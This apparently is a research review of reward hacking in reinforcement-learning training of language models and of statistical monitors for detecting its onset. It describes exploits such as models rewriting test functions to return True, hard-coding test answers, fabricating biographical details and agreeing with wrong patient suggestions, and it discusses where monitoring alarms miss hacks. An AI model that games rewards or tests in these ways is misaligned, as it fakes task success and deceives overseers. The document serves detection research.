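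When Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easier set to 800 steps, the hack rate changed little, which suggests that those four clean runs were not just slow to start hacking. So with the same model, reward and loophole, the seed alone can determine whether a run hacks at all. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers compete with the exploit for reinforcement.

In the medical environment, a patient's question ends with a leading suggestion that is wrong half the time. The model gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. It learns to agree with patients more often, even though a correct answer earns twice the reward. Since the starting model already does this sometimes, hacking has no clear starting point.

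The biography environment is a warning about stand-ins for the true reward. The model writes a paragraph about a famous person, and a judge scores its detail, factual correctness and quality. The loophole consists of counting detail twice. The average scores were:

| | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
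| Trained with the loophole | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The model had learned to invent dates, names and awards, but the overall performance measure, which counts detail only once, rose from 0.96 to 1.46 during this training. Anyone who relied on a fall in that measure to detect the onset of hacking would miss it entirely.

### What brings the onset forward

Deng and colleagues trained enough models to measure how much the onset of hacking depends on the training recipe and how much on chance. Their dataset covers 325 runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19 million responses. Most runs use the same run_tests() loophole, but in 20 runs the exploit is hard-coding the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. Unlike Wong and colleagues, they count a correct solution with a deliberately weak test function as a hack, so the two papers' onsets aren't directly comparable.

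The starting hack rate did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more before training took much longer than some that hacked less to reach the point where half of all responses were hacks. The learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt also affected the onset.

Sampling more responses per prompt could make hacking start at an earlier step. At the starting rate of 0.09% used in the two-behaviour model, a batch of 1,024 responses has a 60% chance of containing at least one exploit, against 21% for a batch of 256. But each step then includes more responses, so hacking can start at an earlier step and still start later when measured by total responses. Suppose that, with 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt moves the onset from step 120 to step 60. The policy would have written about 31,000 responses before the onset with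 16 responses per prompt, and about 61,000 with 64.

Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, where correct answers are rare and compete less with the exploit. This explanation fits Wong and colleagues' result, because making the whole set easier adds correct answers, while reordering it only moves the correct answers away from the hard problems.

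Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict, before training, when hacking will begin. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples responses, then shifts the probabilities for both the sampled prompts and others by amounts learned from real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for a four-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, with an average error of 11.3%.

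For comparison, they ran each target recipe five times and used the median onset to predict the median of five more runs. The average error was 23.5%. One of the eight recipes has zero error under both methods, possibly because most of its runs never hacked and so were assigned the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator is still more accurate, with an error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the repeated runs.

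The second figure matters for interpreting other experiments. If five runs of one recipe aren't enough to predict the median of another five to within about a quarter, a difference of ten or twenty steps between two single runs is little evidence of a real difference.

That is a problem for the experiments by Prime Intellect, which give one onset per condition. They are otherwise very clean. A response either contains the secret word that earns extra reward or it doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether it is a hack. In one set of runs the model wrote stories about an ancient forest:

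| Secret word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% | Average rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, except that for "Tuesday" it uses the 47.7% reached at step 100. The log-odds of rare words rose more slowly, as they would under update rules with a slow start. In the simplest version of the two-behaviour model, log-odds rise at a constant rate, so all five values would be about the same.

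However, the starting frequencies are rough. For the rarest words, they match counts of one, two and three in 640 responses, and a single occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. Even if "Tuesday" had started at the low end of that range, it would have grown by only 0.10 per step.

Rare words may also fit forest stories badly, which could slow them down apart from their rarity. Lyu and colleagues separate rarity from fit in their work on language-model judges. They replaced some of the fine-tuning examples for three starting policies with 14 kinds of exploit. Each kind made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

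Prime Intellect also varied the official task while keeping the secret word "silver". The word appeared in half of all responses after 38 steps when the task was too hard to earn any reward, after 47 to 51 steps when the task reward was already at its maximum, and after 58 to 77 steps when the task reward could still improve. A task reward that stays flat, whether at its minimum or maximum, might therefore be a risk factor. Each result comes from a single run, so the middle of the ordering could easily be luck, but the gap between the fastest and slowest results is large enough to take seriously.

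Khalifa and colleagues studied how earlier training affects when hacking begins in Countdown-Code, their arithmetic environment with an editable test file. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. After fine-tuning on data with about 1.2% hacks, the susceptible models still started reinforcement learning with a hack rate near zero, but began to hack within 100 steps. One eight-billion-parameter model's hack rate stayed near zero throughout.

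They then fixed the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three small models started hacking later with 5% than with the higher shares. So in this environment, a model can have a strong tendency to hack even if its hack rate is near zero at the start of reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuning data would have been a better warning sign than that initial rate.

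### What moved before the onset

None of these experiments shows that KL divergence, entropy or response length moved before the onset. Researchers mostly tracked the rewards and the exploit itself:

| Study | Tracked during training | Movement around the onset | Runs that never hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Proxy reward, clean reward, quirk | Proxy and clean rewards separated, by definition of the onset | The rewards stayed close together |
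| Wong and colleagues | Reward, hack rate, performance | No earlier signal identified | Length jumped in one run without a loophole |
| Deng and colleagues | Response text, rewards, hack rate | No earlier signal identified | No signal reported |
| Prime Intellect | Task reward, secret reward, their variances | Variance of the secret reward peaked within two steps of takeoff | No signal reported |
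| Khalifa and colleagues | Proxy reward, true reward | True reward levelled off or fell at the same time | True reward improved for models trained without fine-tuning |

KL is missing altogether. Deng and colleagues even varied the strength of the KL penalty between recipes, but they describe no KL curves.

The little evidence about length as a warning sign is discouraging. In the health run on self-praise, one of the coding agents diagnosed inflated answers and dated the hack to step 158, which was 302 steps too early. The label is the agent's own, but it suggests that answers had grown noticeably longer well before the model began to praise itself. With a window of 100 steps, a warning at step 158 would count as a false alarm.

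Wong and colleagues saw a more dramatic case in two runs that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Response length suddenly rose until every response hit the limit. Only one of these runs had the loophole, so a length alarm would have caught a real collapse both times but would not have indicated whether the model was hacking. Just 12 of their 670 runs degenerated in some way, and the other ten all involved training against a monitor. Wong and colleagues attribute the entropy collapse in degenerate runs to rewards so uniformly low that the advantages vanished. If so, entropy would be a lagging signal of the collapse.

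Countdown-Code suggests that whether hacking makes responses longer or shorter may depend on the exploit. The model has to return both files in full. One model learned to replace the test function with a line that returns True, which removes most of that file's text. Another left the test alone and changed the target number to one it could reach, which hardly alters the length. Only the first exploit should shorten responses, though Khalifa and colleagues don't describe length curves that would confirm this.

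Reward variance has the best-documented timing. In Prime Intellect's runs, the word "silver" went from appearing in almost no responses to about half of them over roughly 20 steps. The within-group variance of the secret reward rose steeply as the word spread, and peaked when it was in 34% to 58% of responses. This fits the two-behaviour model, in which variance peaks at 50%. The peak therefore coincides with the hack's spread, and only the climb before it could give a warning.

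An engineer would see only the combined reward, not the secret part. Suppose the reward for the secret word carries 30% of the weight and the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.15 within a group. If the two are unrelated, the combined variance is 0.011 before the hack, 0.015 when 5% of responses contain the word, and 0.034 at its peak, when half of them do. The first increase, about 40%, might be visible after averaging over a few steps, but a wider spread of task scores could produce the same rise.

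Prime Intellect also noticed a side effect that can be detected without knowing the secret word. Training on "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, including a 20-point rise for "iron", because the model had started to tell a different kind of story. Training on "copper" had almost no effect on other words, since copper fits easily into a forest story. Sudden shifts in vocabulary might therefore reveal an exploit that doesn't fit the task naturally, but Prime Intellect doesn't report whether these shifts came before the takeoff.

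The quickest way to get better evidence is probably the dataset that Deng and colleagues plan to release. It includes the text, reward and label of the responses at every step, so anyone could compute length and within-group variance and compare them with the onset of hacking in each run that hacked. KL and entropy depend on token probabilities, which the dataset doesn't include, so measuring them would require saved checkpoints or new runs. All the recipes also include a loophole, so to measure false alarms, one would need the same data from runs without a loophole, such as the ten that Wong and colleagues trained in each environment.

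## Statistical tests on logged rewards: jumps, early saturation and two-peaked scores

Hacking raises the reward, so it should leave a trace in the reward log, which every run keeps. An engineer can look for jumps or early plateaus in mean reward over time, or look at how all the rewards from one step are distributed.

### Sudden jumps

A change-point detector such as CUSUM can detect a jump in mean reward, but CUSUM needs an assumed distribution for readings after the change, which is hard to choose when the size of the jump is unknown. Bayesian online change-point detection doesn't need this assumption. After each reading, it assigns a probability to each possible number of steps since the last change (*Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, 2023).

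Suppose 30% of responses have been earning a reward of 1. The engineer expects this rate to change about once per 100 steps and treats every new rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If 39% of the next batch of 256 responses earn the reward, that is about three standard errors above 30%, but the probability that the rate has changed is only 9% because changes are rare. If the following batch is also at 39%, the probability rises to about 90%. Smaller jumps take longer to confirm, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that noise in reward streams can delay detection.

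A jump in reward would at best coincide with the start of the hack. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model's reward rose as the model began to exploit a loophole. Jumps also have several harmless causes.

A change of prompts can shift mean reward, which jumps at once when a curriculum moves to easier problems and falls when it moves to harder ones. The recovery after a fall is worth checking closely, because Deng and colleagues found that going from easy to hard prompts makes hacking worse.

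Fixing a bug in the scorer can also make reward jump. *What Broke & Why* describes reward functions that return no value for some responses, and training software that silently counts those missing values as 0. If a fifth of correct answers are affected and the policy solves half of its problems, mean reward is 0.4. Fixing the bug raises it to 0.5 in one step, with no change in the policy.

The policy may also have learned a real skill abruptly. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the share of programming puzzles that a four-billion-parameter model fully solved stayed flat for a long time and then surged. The same pattern appeared on bouncing-ball simulations and with a 14-billion-parameter model. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives such curves for training on problems of mixed difficulty. Long problems earn almost no reward for a while, but practice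 on shorter ones keeps improving the features that the long ones require.

The speed of the jump helps separate these causes. In the two-behaviour model with a constant log-odds rate of 0.088, an exploit's share can grow by at most about two percentage points per step. A ten-point jump in one step therefore probably comes from a change in the prompts or the scorer. Engineers can check by rescoring saved responses from before the jump with the current scorer and running an older checkpoint on the current prompts. If neither check gives a higher reward than before the jump, the policy has changed, and somebody has to read its responses to see whether it learned a skill or an exploit.

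### Early saturation

Training reward can also level off while reward on new problems lags behind. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh and colleagues turn this comparison into a number. They assume that both rewards approach a plateau R∞ exponentially, so that

−log(R∞ − R(t)) = λt − log(R∞ − R₀),

where R₀ is the starting reward and λ is the rate of approach. They estimate λ in a rolling window, separately for training problems and held-out ones, and compute

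coupling ratio = λ(held-out) / |λ(training)|.

A ratio of held-out λ to training λ near 1 is treated as healthy, and a ratio falling towards 0 as a sign of hacking. Here λ is the exponential rate at which reward approaches its plateau. Suppose training reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 over 100 steps, with a plateau at 0.80. The remaining distance halves, so λ is about 0.0069 per step. If held-out reward rises from 0.50 to 0.55 over the same steps, with a plateau at 0.70, the remaining distance shrinks by a quarter and λ is about 0.0029. The ratio is then 0.42.

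Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics with groups of 4 and 16. With groups of 4, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed the hacking signature, with ratios below 1 throughout. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with groups of 16 was the healthiest run, and its ratio stayed near 1 for the middle 80% of training.

The ratio becomes unreliable late in training. Once training reward stops rising, its estimated rate of change is close to zero, and dividing by it produces very large values. If both rates are 0.002, the ratio is 1. If the estimated training rate then drops to 0.0001, the ratio jumps to 20 even though the held-out rate hasn't changed. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues dismiss the late spikes in their own plots as numerical artefacts.

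The ratio isn't an early warning in its present form either, because R∞ comes from a curve fitted to the whole run. The held-out data were also sparse, with one measurement every 100 steps. With groups of 4, most of the held-out curves fitted poorly (R² of roughly 0.55 to 0.69), including those for the two runs with the hacking signature.

There is little reason to think either model was hacking. The reward checked the final answer against the correct one, and nobody had planted an exploit. On GSM-Plus, a related set of word problems, the flagged DeepSeek-7B run raised accuracy from 25.6% to 40.3%. A run of the same model with groups of 16 had a healthier ratio but reached only 30.8%.

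More fundamentally, the same answer check scored both the training and held-out problems, so an exploit that works on any problem, such as overwriting the test file, would raise both rewards together and leave the ratio near 1.

Ordinary overfitting, however, does produce a lag. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for 20 passes through the data, rewarding only correct answers. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems climbed from 68.7% to 77.1% while accuracy on new problems stayed near 72%, so the coupling ratio would have fallen towards zero.

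Early saturation can be a sign of memorisation too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) define the saturation step in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* as the first at which training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. When they trained models on only eight problems with correct rewards, Llama models saturated between steps 29 and 61, and Qwen models between steps 150 and 302. In mathematics, the Llama model had gained 10.8 points on a standard benchmark by the time it saturated, compared with 29.7 and 32.1 for two Qwen models. Even severe errors in the reward may not show in the training curve. When Rahman and colleagues corrupted up to 90% of the answer labels, the Llama model's training reward followed much the same path as with clean labels.

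A model can keep improving after its training accuracy saturates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training accuracy on a single problem saturated before step 100, but average test accuracy rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540.

Researchers sometimes call any such gap reward hacking. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) uses the term for an average gap of 6.47 points between training and evaluation accuracy. It attributes the gap to a policy that did well under the sampling used in training but worse under standard decoding, which is a real problem but different from exploiting the reward.

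To distinguish overfitting from hacking, an engineer needs to change the prompts and the scorer separately:

| Problem | New prompts, same scorer | Training prompts, independent scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to correct answers | Lags | Keeps pace |
| Exploit that works on any prompt | Keeps pace | Lags |
| Memorised wrong answers | Lags | Lags |

With a learned reward model, a plateau can be a good place to stop. Fu and colleagues subtracted a reference response's score from each response's score and passed the difference x through the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Raising x from 3 to 5 then increases the reward only from 0.95 to 0.99. The policy still had a high win rate around the point where training reward levelled off, so they suggest using the plateau as a stopping signal. With unbounded scores, waiting for a plateau would not have helped, because the proxy reward kept rising while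 the win rate fell. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on unbounded scores won only 0.37% of comparisons with its starting model on one benchmark.

### Two-peaked scores

An exploit can also change the distribution of rewards. Suppose a judge scores 200 answers between 0 and 1, and the policy then starts to use an exploit in 20% of its answers that always scores above 0.97:

| Score | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1.0 |
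|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without the exploit | 20 | 50 | 70 | 45 | 15 |
| Answers with the exploit in 20% | 16 | 40 | 56 | 36 | 52 |

The mean rises by only 0.10, which could be ordinary progress, but the scores now have a second peak near the maximum.

Hartigan's dip test checks for such a peak using the cumulative distribution, the share of scores at or below each value. If the scores have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. A second peak makes it steepen again. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. The test compares this distance with the dips that occur by chance in samples of the same size from a flat distribution. In the example, the dip is about 0.055, which exceeds the 5% threshold of roughly 0.037 for 200 scores, so the test would detect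 the second peak.

If honest scores have a single peak, an exploit used in a share h of responses produces a dip of at most h/2. With 200 scores, the exploit therefore has to reach about 7% of responses before the test is likely to detect it. In the constant-rate model this happens near step 51, 29 steps before the exploit reaches half of all responses. Pooling 2,000 scores would lower the required share to a little over 2%.

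That is the best case, because it assumes the hacked scores form a narrow cluster far from the honest ones. Two bell-shaped clusters of equal size and spread merge into one peak if their averages differ by no more than two standard deviations, so padding that raises scores by half a standard deviation would not produce a second peak.

Scores in healthy runs can also have two peaks. A batch of easy and hard prompts may have one cluster of scores near 0.9 and another near 0.4. Subtracting each prompt's initial average score from its later scores removes much of this effect, but a legitimate new skill can still add a cluster of high scores.

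The dip test is useless for binary rewards because its result depends only on the success rate, which the mean reward already gives. Every reward is 0 or 1, so the distribution has two peaks whenever some responses succeed and others fail. If a share p of responses succeeds, the dip is p/2 or (1 − p)/2, whichever is smaller. At a 30% success rate, the dip is 0.15, far above the threshold, whether the successes are legitimate or come from reward hacking.

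### Rising and collapsing variance

Sources give conflicting advice on reward variance. rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, a documentation page for a monitoring tool, recommends an alarm for a sudden rise in variance across the batch, because some responses may be exploiting the reward while others aren't. *RAGEN* (2025), a study of language-model agents trained mostly on simple games, treats a fall in the within-group standard deviation as an early warning.

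Reward variance rises while a rare exploit spreads and falls once most responses earn the reward. *RAGEN* is about collapse, which is a different failure from reward hacking.

With binary rewards, the success rate before the hack determines which alarms can detect it. Variance can't exceed 0.25, so an alarm set at three times the baseline variance, rlwatch's default, can go off only if the success rate started below about 9% or above 91%. Real progress from 2% to 10% also sets it off, because it raises the variance 4.6-fold.

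If the policy already hacks often, there may be no rise to detect. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the share of responses that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Hacks, meaning responses that passed without being correct, therefore rose from 39% of all responses to about 97%. If all prompts are treated alike, the variance of the pass/fail reward fell from 0.21 to 0.006.

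A fall in reward variance can precede a collapse by many steps. In *RAGEN*, when an agent was trained with PPO to cross a slippery grid, the within-group standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, and mean reward collapsed at step 90. But performance was near-optimal when the standard deviation dropped, and variance has to be low when nearly every attempt succeeds. On a task of choosing between two uncertain payoffs, the standard deviation reached its minimum around step 70 and reward peaked at step 120, so stopping at the minimum would have missed about 50 steps of improvement.

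*RAGEN* provides some evidence that low-variance prompts contribute to the collapse. On the grid task, training only on the 75% of prompts with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only the top 50% prevented it.

*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a run in which neither alarm would have worked well. A seven-billion-parameter model learned to make slides using a set of tools. One tool, which reviewed the slides, always reported success and earned 0.01 per call. The model eventually called it on every turn and made no slides at all. The range below is the difference between the highest and lowest logged reward in each period, a rough substitute for variance:

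| Steps | Average reward | Range | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.95 | 0.44 | |
| 150–199 | −0.66 | 0.81 | |
| 200–249 | −0.59 | 0.69 | 95.8% at step 200 |
| 300–349 | −0.24 | 0.69 | 0% at step 300 |
| 350–399 | −0.13 | 0.38 | |
| 400–449 | −0.11 | 0.31 | |

The range widened while the model was still improving and didn't clearly narrow until after step 350, when the model had already stopped completing tasks. The researchers initially took the wide range at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety.

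*EvoTrainer* (2026) reports another case in which reward variance collapsed as the agent learned a shortcut. It multiplied a software agent's reward by a factor that fell from 1.0 to 0.7 as the agent took more turns. The agent ended up taking about one turn per task, and rewards were identical within nearly every group. Without the factor, training remained viable for hundreds of steps.

But variance also falls in runs without reward hacking. In the overfitting experiment by Chen and colleagues, the weight of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. The within-group variance is 0.11 for a problem solved in seven of eight attempts and zero for one solved in all eight.

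In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues found that within-prompt reward variance had a rank correlation of −0.14 with entropy, 0.12 with response length and 0.63 with task reward. Variance therefore provides information that is mostly missing from the entropy and length panels. Its positive correlation with task reward is also a reason not to treat high variance as suspicious by default.

However, part of that correlation may come from how variance is calculated. With binary rewards, improving from 10% to 40% success raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.24, while improving from 60% to 90% lowers it by the same amount. The sign of the correlation would then depend on how hard the tasks are. Chance events in the environment can also raise variance. When Wang and colleagues made the grid task almost entirely random, selecting prompts by variance no longer helped.

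A rise in variance on prompts that the policy used to fail is therefore a good reason to read the newly rewarded responses. If variance falls, the engineer should count the groups in which every response failed separately from those in which every response earned the reward. An increase in all-failed groups suggests collapse, while an increase in all-rewarded groups could come from either mastery or an exploit. If the reward has several components, each needs its own variance curve, because *What Broke & Why* warns that the policy can collapse onto whichever component varies most.

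### Data for a proper test

No published study appears to have tested a change-point detector, the coupling ratio or the dip test on matched hacked and clean runs and reported lead times and false-alarm rates. *RAGEN-2* reports correlations, but they relate variance to task performance, not to the onset of a hack.

Researchers could test change-point detectors on the dataset that Deng and colleagues plan to release. The CHERRL runs by Wang and colleagues suit the dip test better, because a judge gives graded scores and the onsets are known. In most of these runs, the planted quirk adds 0.5 to a response's score. If the clean scores are roughly bell-shaped, the combined scores at a 50% hack rate have two peaks only when the standard deviation of the clean scores is below 0.25. The test might therefore miss some of these hacks even after they have become widespread.

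## Prompt-by-prompt analysis: hacks that averages hide

Tests on mean reward or on a whole batch of scores can miss a hack that affects only a few tasks. Suppose a coding run trains on 1,000 tasks and 30% of its responses succeed. On 20 of the tasks, honest responses succeed only 5% of the time, and the policy goes from using an exploit in 0.09% of responses to using it in all of them. Honest responses average 500 tokens and exploits 100. If nothing else changes, the log looks like this:

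| Quantity | All tasks, before | All tasks, after | The 20 hacked tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Mean length (tokens) | 500 | 492 | 100 |
| KL from the starting policy (nats per response) | 0 | 0.14 | 7.0 |

Chance moves the mean reward of 256 responses by about 0.03. If individual lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, chance moves their mean by about 12 tokens. The hack wouldn't show up in either average. But the success rate on the hacked task has risen from 5% to 16 out of 16 responses, which would almost never happen by chance.

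But the record for each task has gaps. By default, Deng and colleagues use 16 prompts per step, and their larger set has 992 problems, so each problem appears about once every 62 steps. In the constant-rate model, an exploit goes from 5% to 50% of responses in 34 steps, so a task could go from almost no hacks to mostly hacks between one appearance and the next. Sampling a fixed panel of prompts at every checkpoint gives a more regular record but covers fewer tasks.

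Real hacks can be this concentrated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on software and research tasks. The model hacked in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. Because o3 was already trained, the tests don't show how the hacking developed.

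### Sorting prompts by the direction of their scores

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, followed 64 prompts through training. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and most trained with PPO against a learned reward model. Two outside judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each scored the helpfulness of every response from 1 to 10. Abahana then compared the responses to the same prompt at neighbouring checkpoints. Thirty pairs of checkpoints and 64 prompts gave 1,920 transitions, which the paper sorts by the direction of the proxy reward and the first judge's score:

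| Proxy reward | First judge's score | Abahana's label | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed or ambiguous | 724 |

A separate label, evaluator gaming, marks the 75 transitions in which the two judges moved in opposite directions.

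In one transition labelled as hacking, the policy first answered a question about tax software with H&R Block and TurboTax. At the next checkpoint, it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Hacking was most common under what Abahana calls aggressive PPO, which has no KL penalty. There, 37 of 256 transitions were hacks, or 14.45%, with a 95% interval from 10.2% to 18.8%. Subtracting a measure of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered the share to about 11%, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The rate was 0.8% at a KL coefficient of 0.01 and 9.4% at 0.03, so it didn't fall steadily as the penalty grew stronger.

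In 3 of the 12 settings where individual prompts showed hacking, the checkpoint averages did not. One of those three had only one hacked transition out of 128, so the count could easily have been two. The change between steps 600 and 1,000 of aggressive PPO is a clearer example. The average proxy reward fell and the judge's average score rose, which is the opposite of hacking, but on 12 of the 64 prompts the proxy reward rose and the judge's score fell.

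### How much of the pattern is noise

Many of these labels could come from random changes in the scores. Both scores moved in 448 transitions, and the four combinations of up and down were about equally common. If the two directions were unrelated, about 115 transitions would count as hacking, compared with the 127 observed. Under aggressive PPO, 34 would be expected and 37 were observed. Some of these responses clearly got worse, as in the tax example, but the total is weak evidence that training systematically exploited the reward model.

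The models trained without PPO provide a rough estimate of the judge's noise. In 418 of their 512 transitions, neither score changed, and in the other 94 only one did. A reward model gives almost any new text a slightly different score, so if the responses had changed, both scores would probably have moved in at least some transitions. The simplest explanation is that these models repeated the same responses and the judge changed its score in 94 transitions (18%). If half of those changes were decreases, and the proxy reward rose half of the time for unrelated reasons, noise alone would result in about 4.6% of transitions being labeled as hacks.

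Repeated scoring also shows that judges are noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times each. About 45% of the variance in scores was noise, and a single score had a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 1.7 points, so a one-point fall could be noise. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, the default for Abahana's second judge, but the hacking labels depend on the first judge, which could be more or less noisy.

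Abahana tested the labels by ignoring changes smaller than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 points, the number of hacks fell from 127 to 86. But the judges mostly gave whole-number scores, so this threshold mainly removes small changes in the proxy reward. It doesn't remove one-point drops in the judge's score, which are more likely to result from noise.

Abahana also argues that hacking concentrates on particular prompts, since 38 of the 64 had at least two hacked transitions and the worst had five. But 127 hacks scattered at random over 64 prompts would also leave about 38 prompts with two or more, and about one with six or more. The counts are therefore no evidence that some prompts are more prone to hacking than others. Abahana's data support checking individual prompts more because averages can hide changes in opposite directions than because the same prompts keep failing.

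### A warning before the transition

Abahana also tried to predict which transitions would be hacks from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. The inputs were the proxy reward, both judges' scores, their disagreement, reward-model uncertainty, KL, response length, and measures of diversity and repetition. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, had a ROC-AUC of 0.821. ROC-AUC is the chance that the regression gives a randomly chosen hack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-hack, so random guessing would give 0.5.

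In the test set, 6.6% of transitions were hacks. The model caught 79% of them (recall 0.789), but only a sixth of its alarms were correct (precision 0.167). With 576 test transitions, these figures imply about 38 hacks and 180 alarms, of which 30 were correct and 150 false. A reviewer who read the flagged transitions would cover 31% of the test set and find hacks 2.5 times as often as by reading at random. The model is accurate enough for choosing what to read, but not for stopping a run automatically.

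Even these results are probably too favourable, because Abahana assigned transitions to the training and test sets at random. Each prompt had 30 transitions, so about 21 were in the training set and nine in the test set. The model could have learned to recognise a prompt or a run instead of the signs of an approaching hack.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates the problem with an invented test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person has ten records and these are split randomly into training and test sets, a program can score 100% by recognising each person's speed, but it scores about 50% on people it has never seen.

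Researchers who detect false answers from a language model's internal activity have measured how much a random split can inflate results. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) used ten answers to each question. Splitting the answers at random put about 94% of questions in both the training and test sets, and raised ROC-AUC by from less than one point to more than 13 on a 100-point scale. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a random split raised one detector's score from 0.730 to 0.904 but another's only from 0.908 to 0.917, so the inflation depends heavily on the detector.

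In Abahana's data, recognising the run probably helps more than recognising the prompt, because the hack rate differs between settings but not clearly between prompts. The 512 transitions from models trained without PPO contain no hacks. If the regression gave all of them lower risk scores than every hack, its ROC-AUC on the remaining transitions would be only about 0.75. Abahana acknowledges that the result doesn't show transfer to new prompts or runs. Testing on entire held-out runs, and computing ROC-AUC separately within each one, would stop the regression from benefiting from recognising the run or from differences in hack rate between runs.

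### Which measurements carried the prediction

The strongest predictor was a high previous score from the first judge, with a coefficient of +0.959. An increase of one standard deviation in that score multiplied the odds of a hack by about 2.6. A low previous proxy reward also predicted hacking, with a coefficient of −0.432.

Regression to the mean would produce both results. A response with an unusually high judge score probably got it partly by luck, so the next score tends to be lower, and an unusually low proxy reward tends to be followed by a higher one. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) show in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that if two measurements are unrelated and equally variable, the first correlates at −0.71 with the change between them. They mention trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work better in patients with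 higher initial readings, an effect that disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

Noise in the judge's scores can make these labels predictable. Suppose every response deserves a 4, the judge gives 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and the proxy reward rises at random half the time. After a 5, the next score is lower two-thirds of the time, and the proxy rises in half of those cases, so a third of the transitions count as hacks. A sixth count as hacks after a 4, and none do after a 3. Predicting hacks from the previous score therefore gives a ROC-AUC of 0.77, even though quality never changes.

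The usual dashboard signals contributed less. Longer responses predicted more hacking (+0.484), but higher KL (−0.276) and higher reward-model uncertainty (−0.163) predicted less hacking, although alarms would normally be set to trigger on high values of both. Abahana warns against interpreting the coefficients' signs causally, since the inputs are correlated.

Scoring every response at least twice would help, because one score could serve as the predictor and an independent one could define the label. A first score that was high by chance would then no longer produce both the warning and the apparent fall. Chiolero and colleagues describe this approach and note that noise in the separate measurement makes any real relationship look weaker. Averaging several scores for each purpose reduces this weakening.

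### Prompts from which a hack spreads

The prompts with the most hacks are not necessarily the most dangerous ones to train on. In Deng and colleagues' simulator, each prompt has a learned "sender" vector u for hacking and a "receiver" vector v. A hack on prompt i with advantage A pushes the log-odds of hacking on prompt j by an amount proportional to

A · (vⱼ · uᵢ).

The researchers use these learned effects to rank prompts by how strongly a hack on one raises hacking on the others. Suppose the policy hacks prompt A in 30% of responses, and each hack raises the average log-odds of hacking on the other prompts by 0.001. It hacks prompt B in only 2% of responses, but each hack raises the average log-odds on the other prompts by 0.05. If the hacks have equal advantages, prompt B contributes more than three times as much to the spread of hacking.

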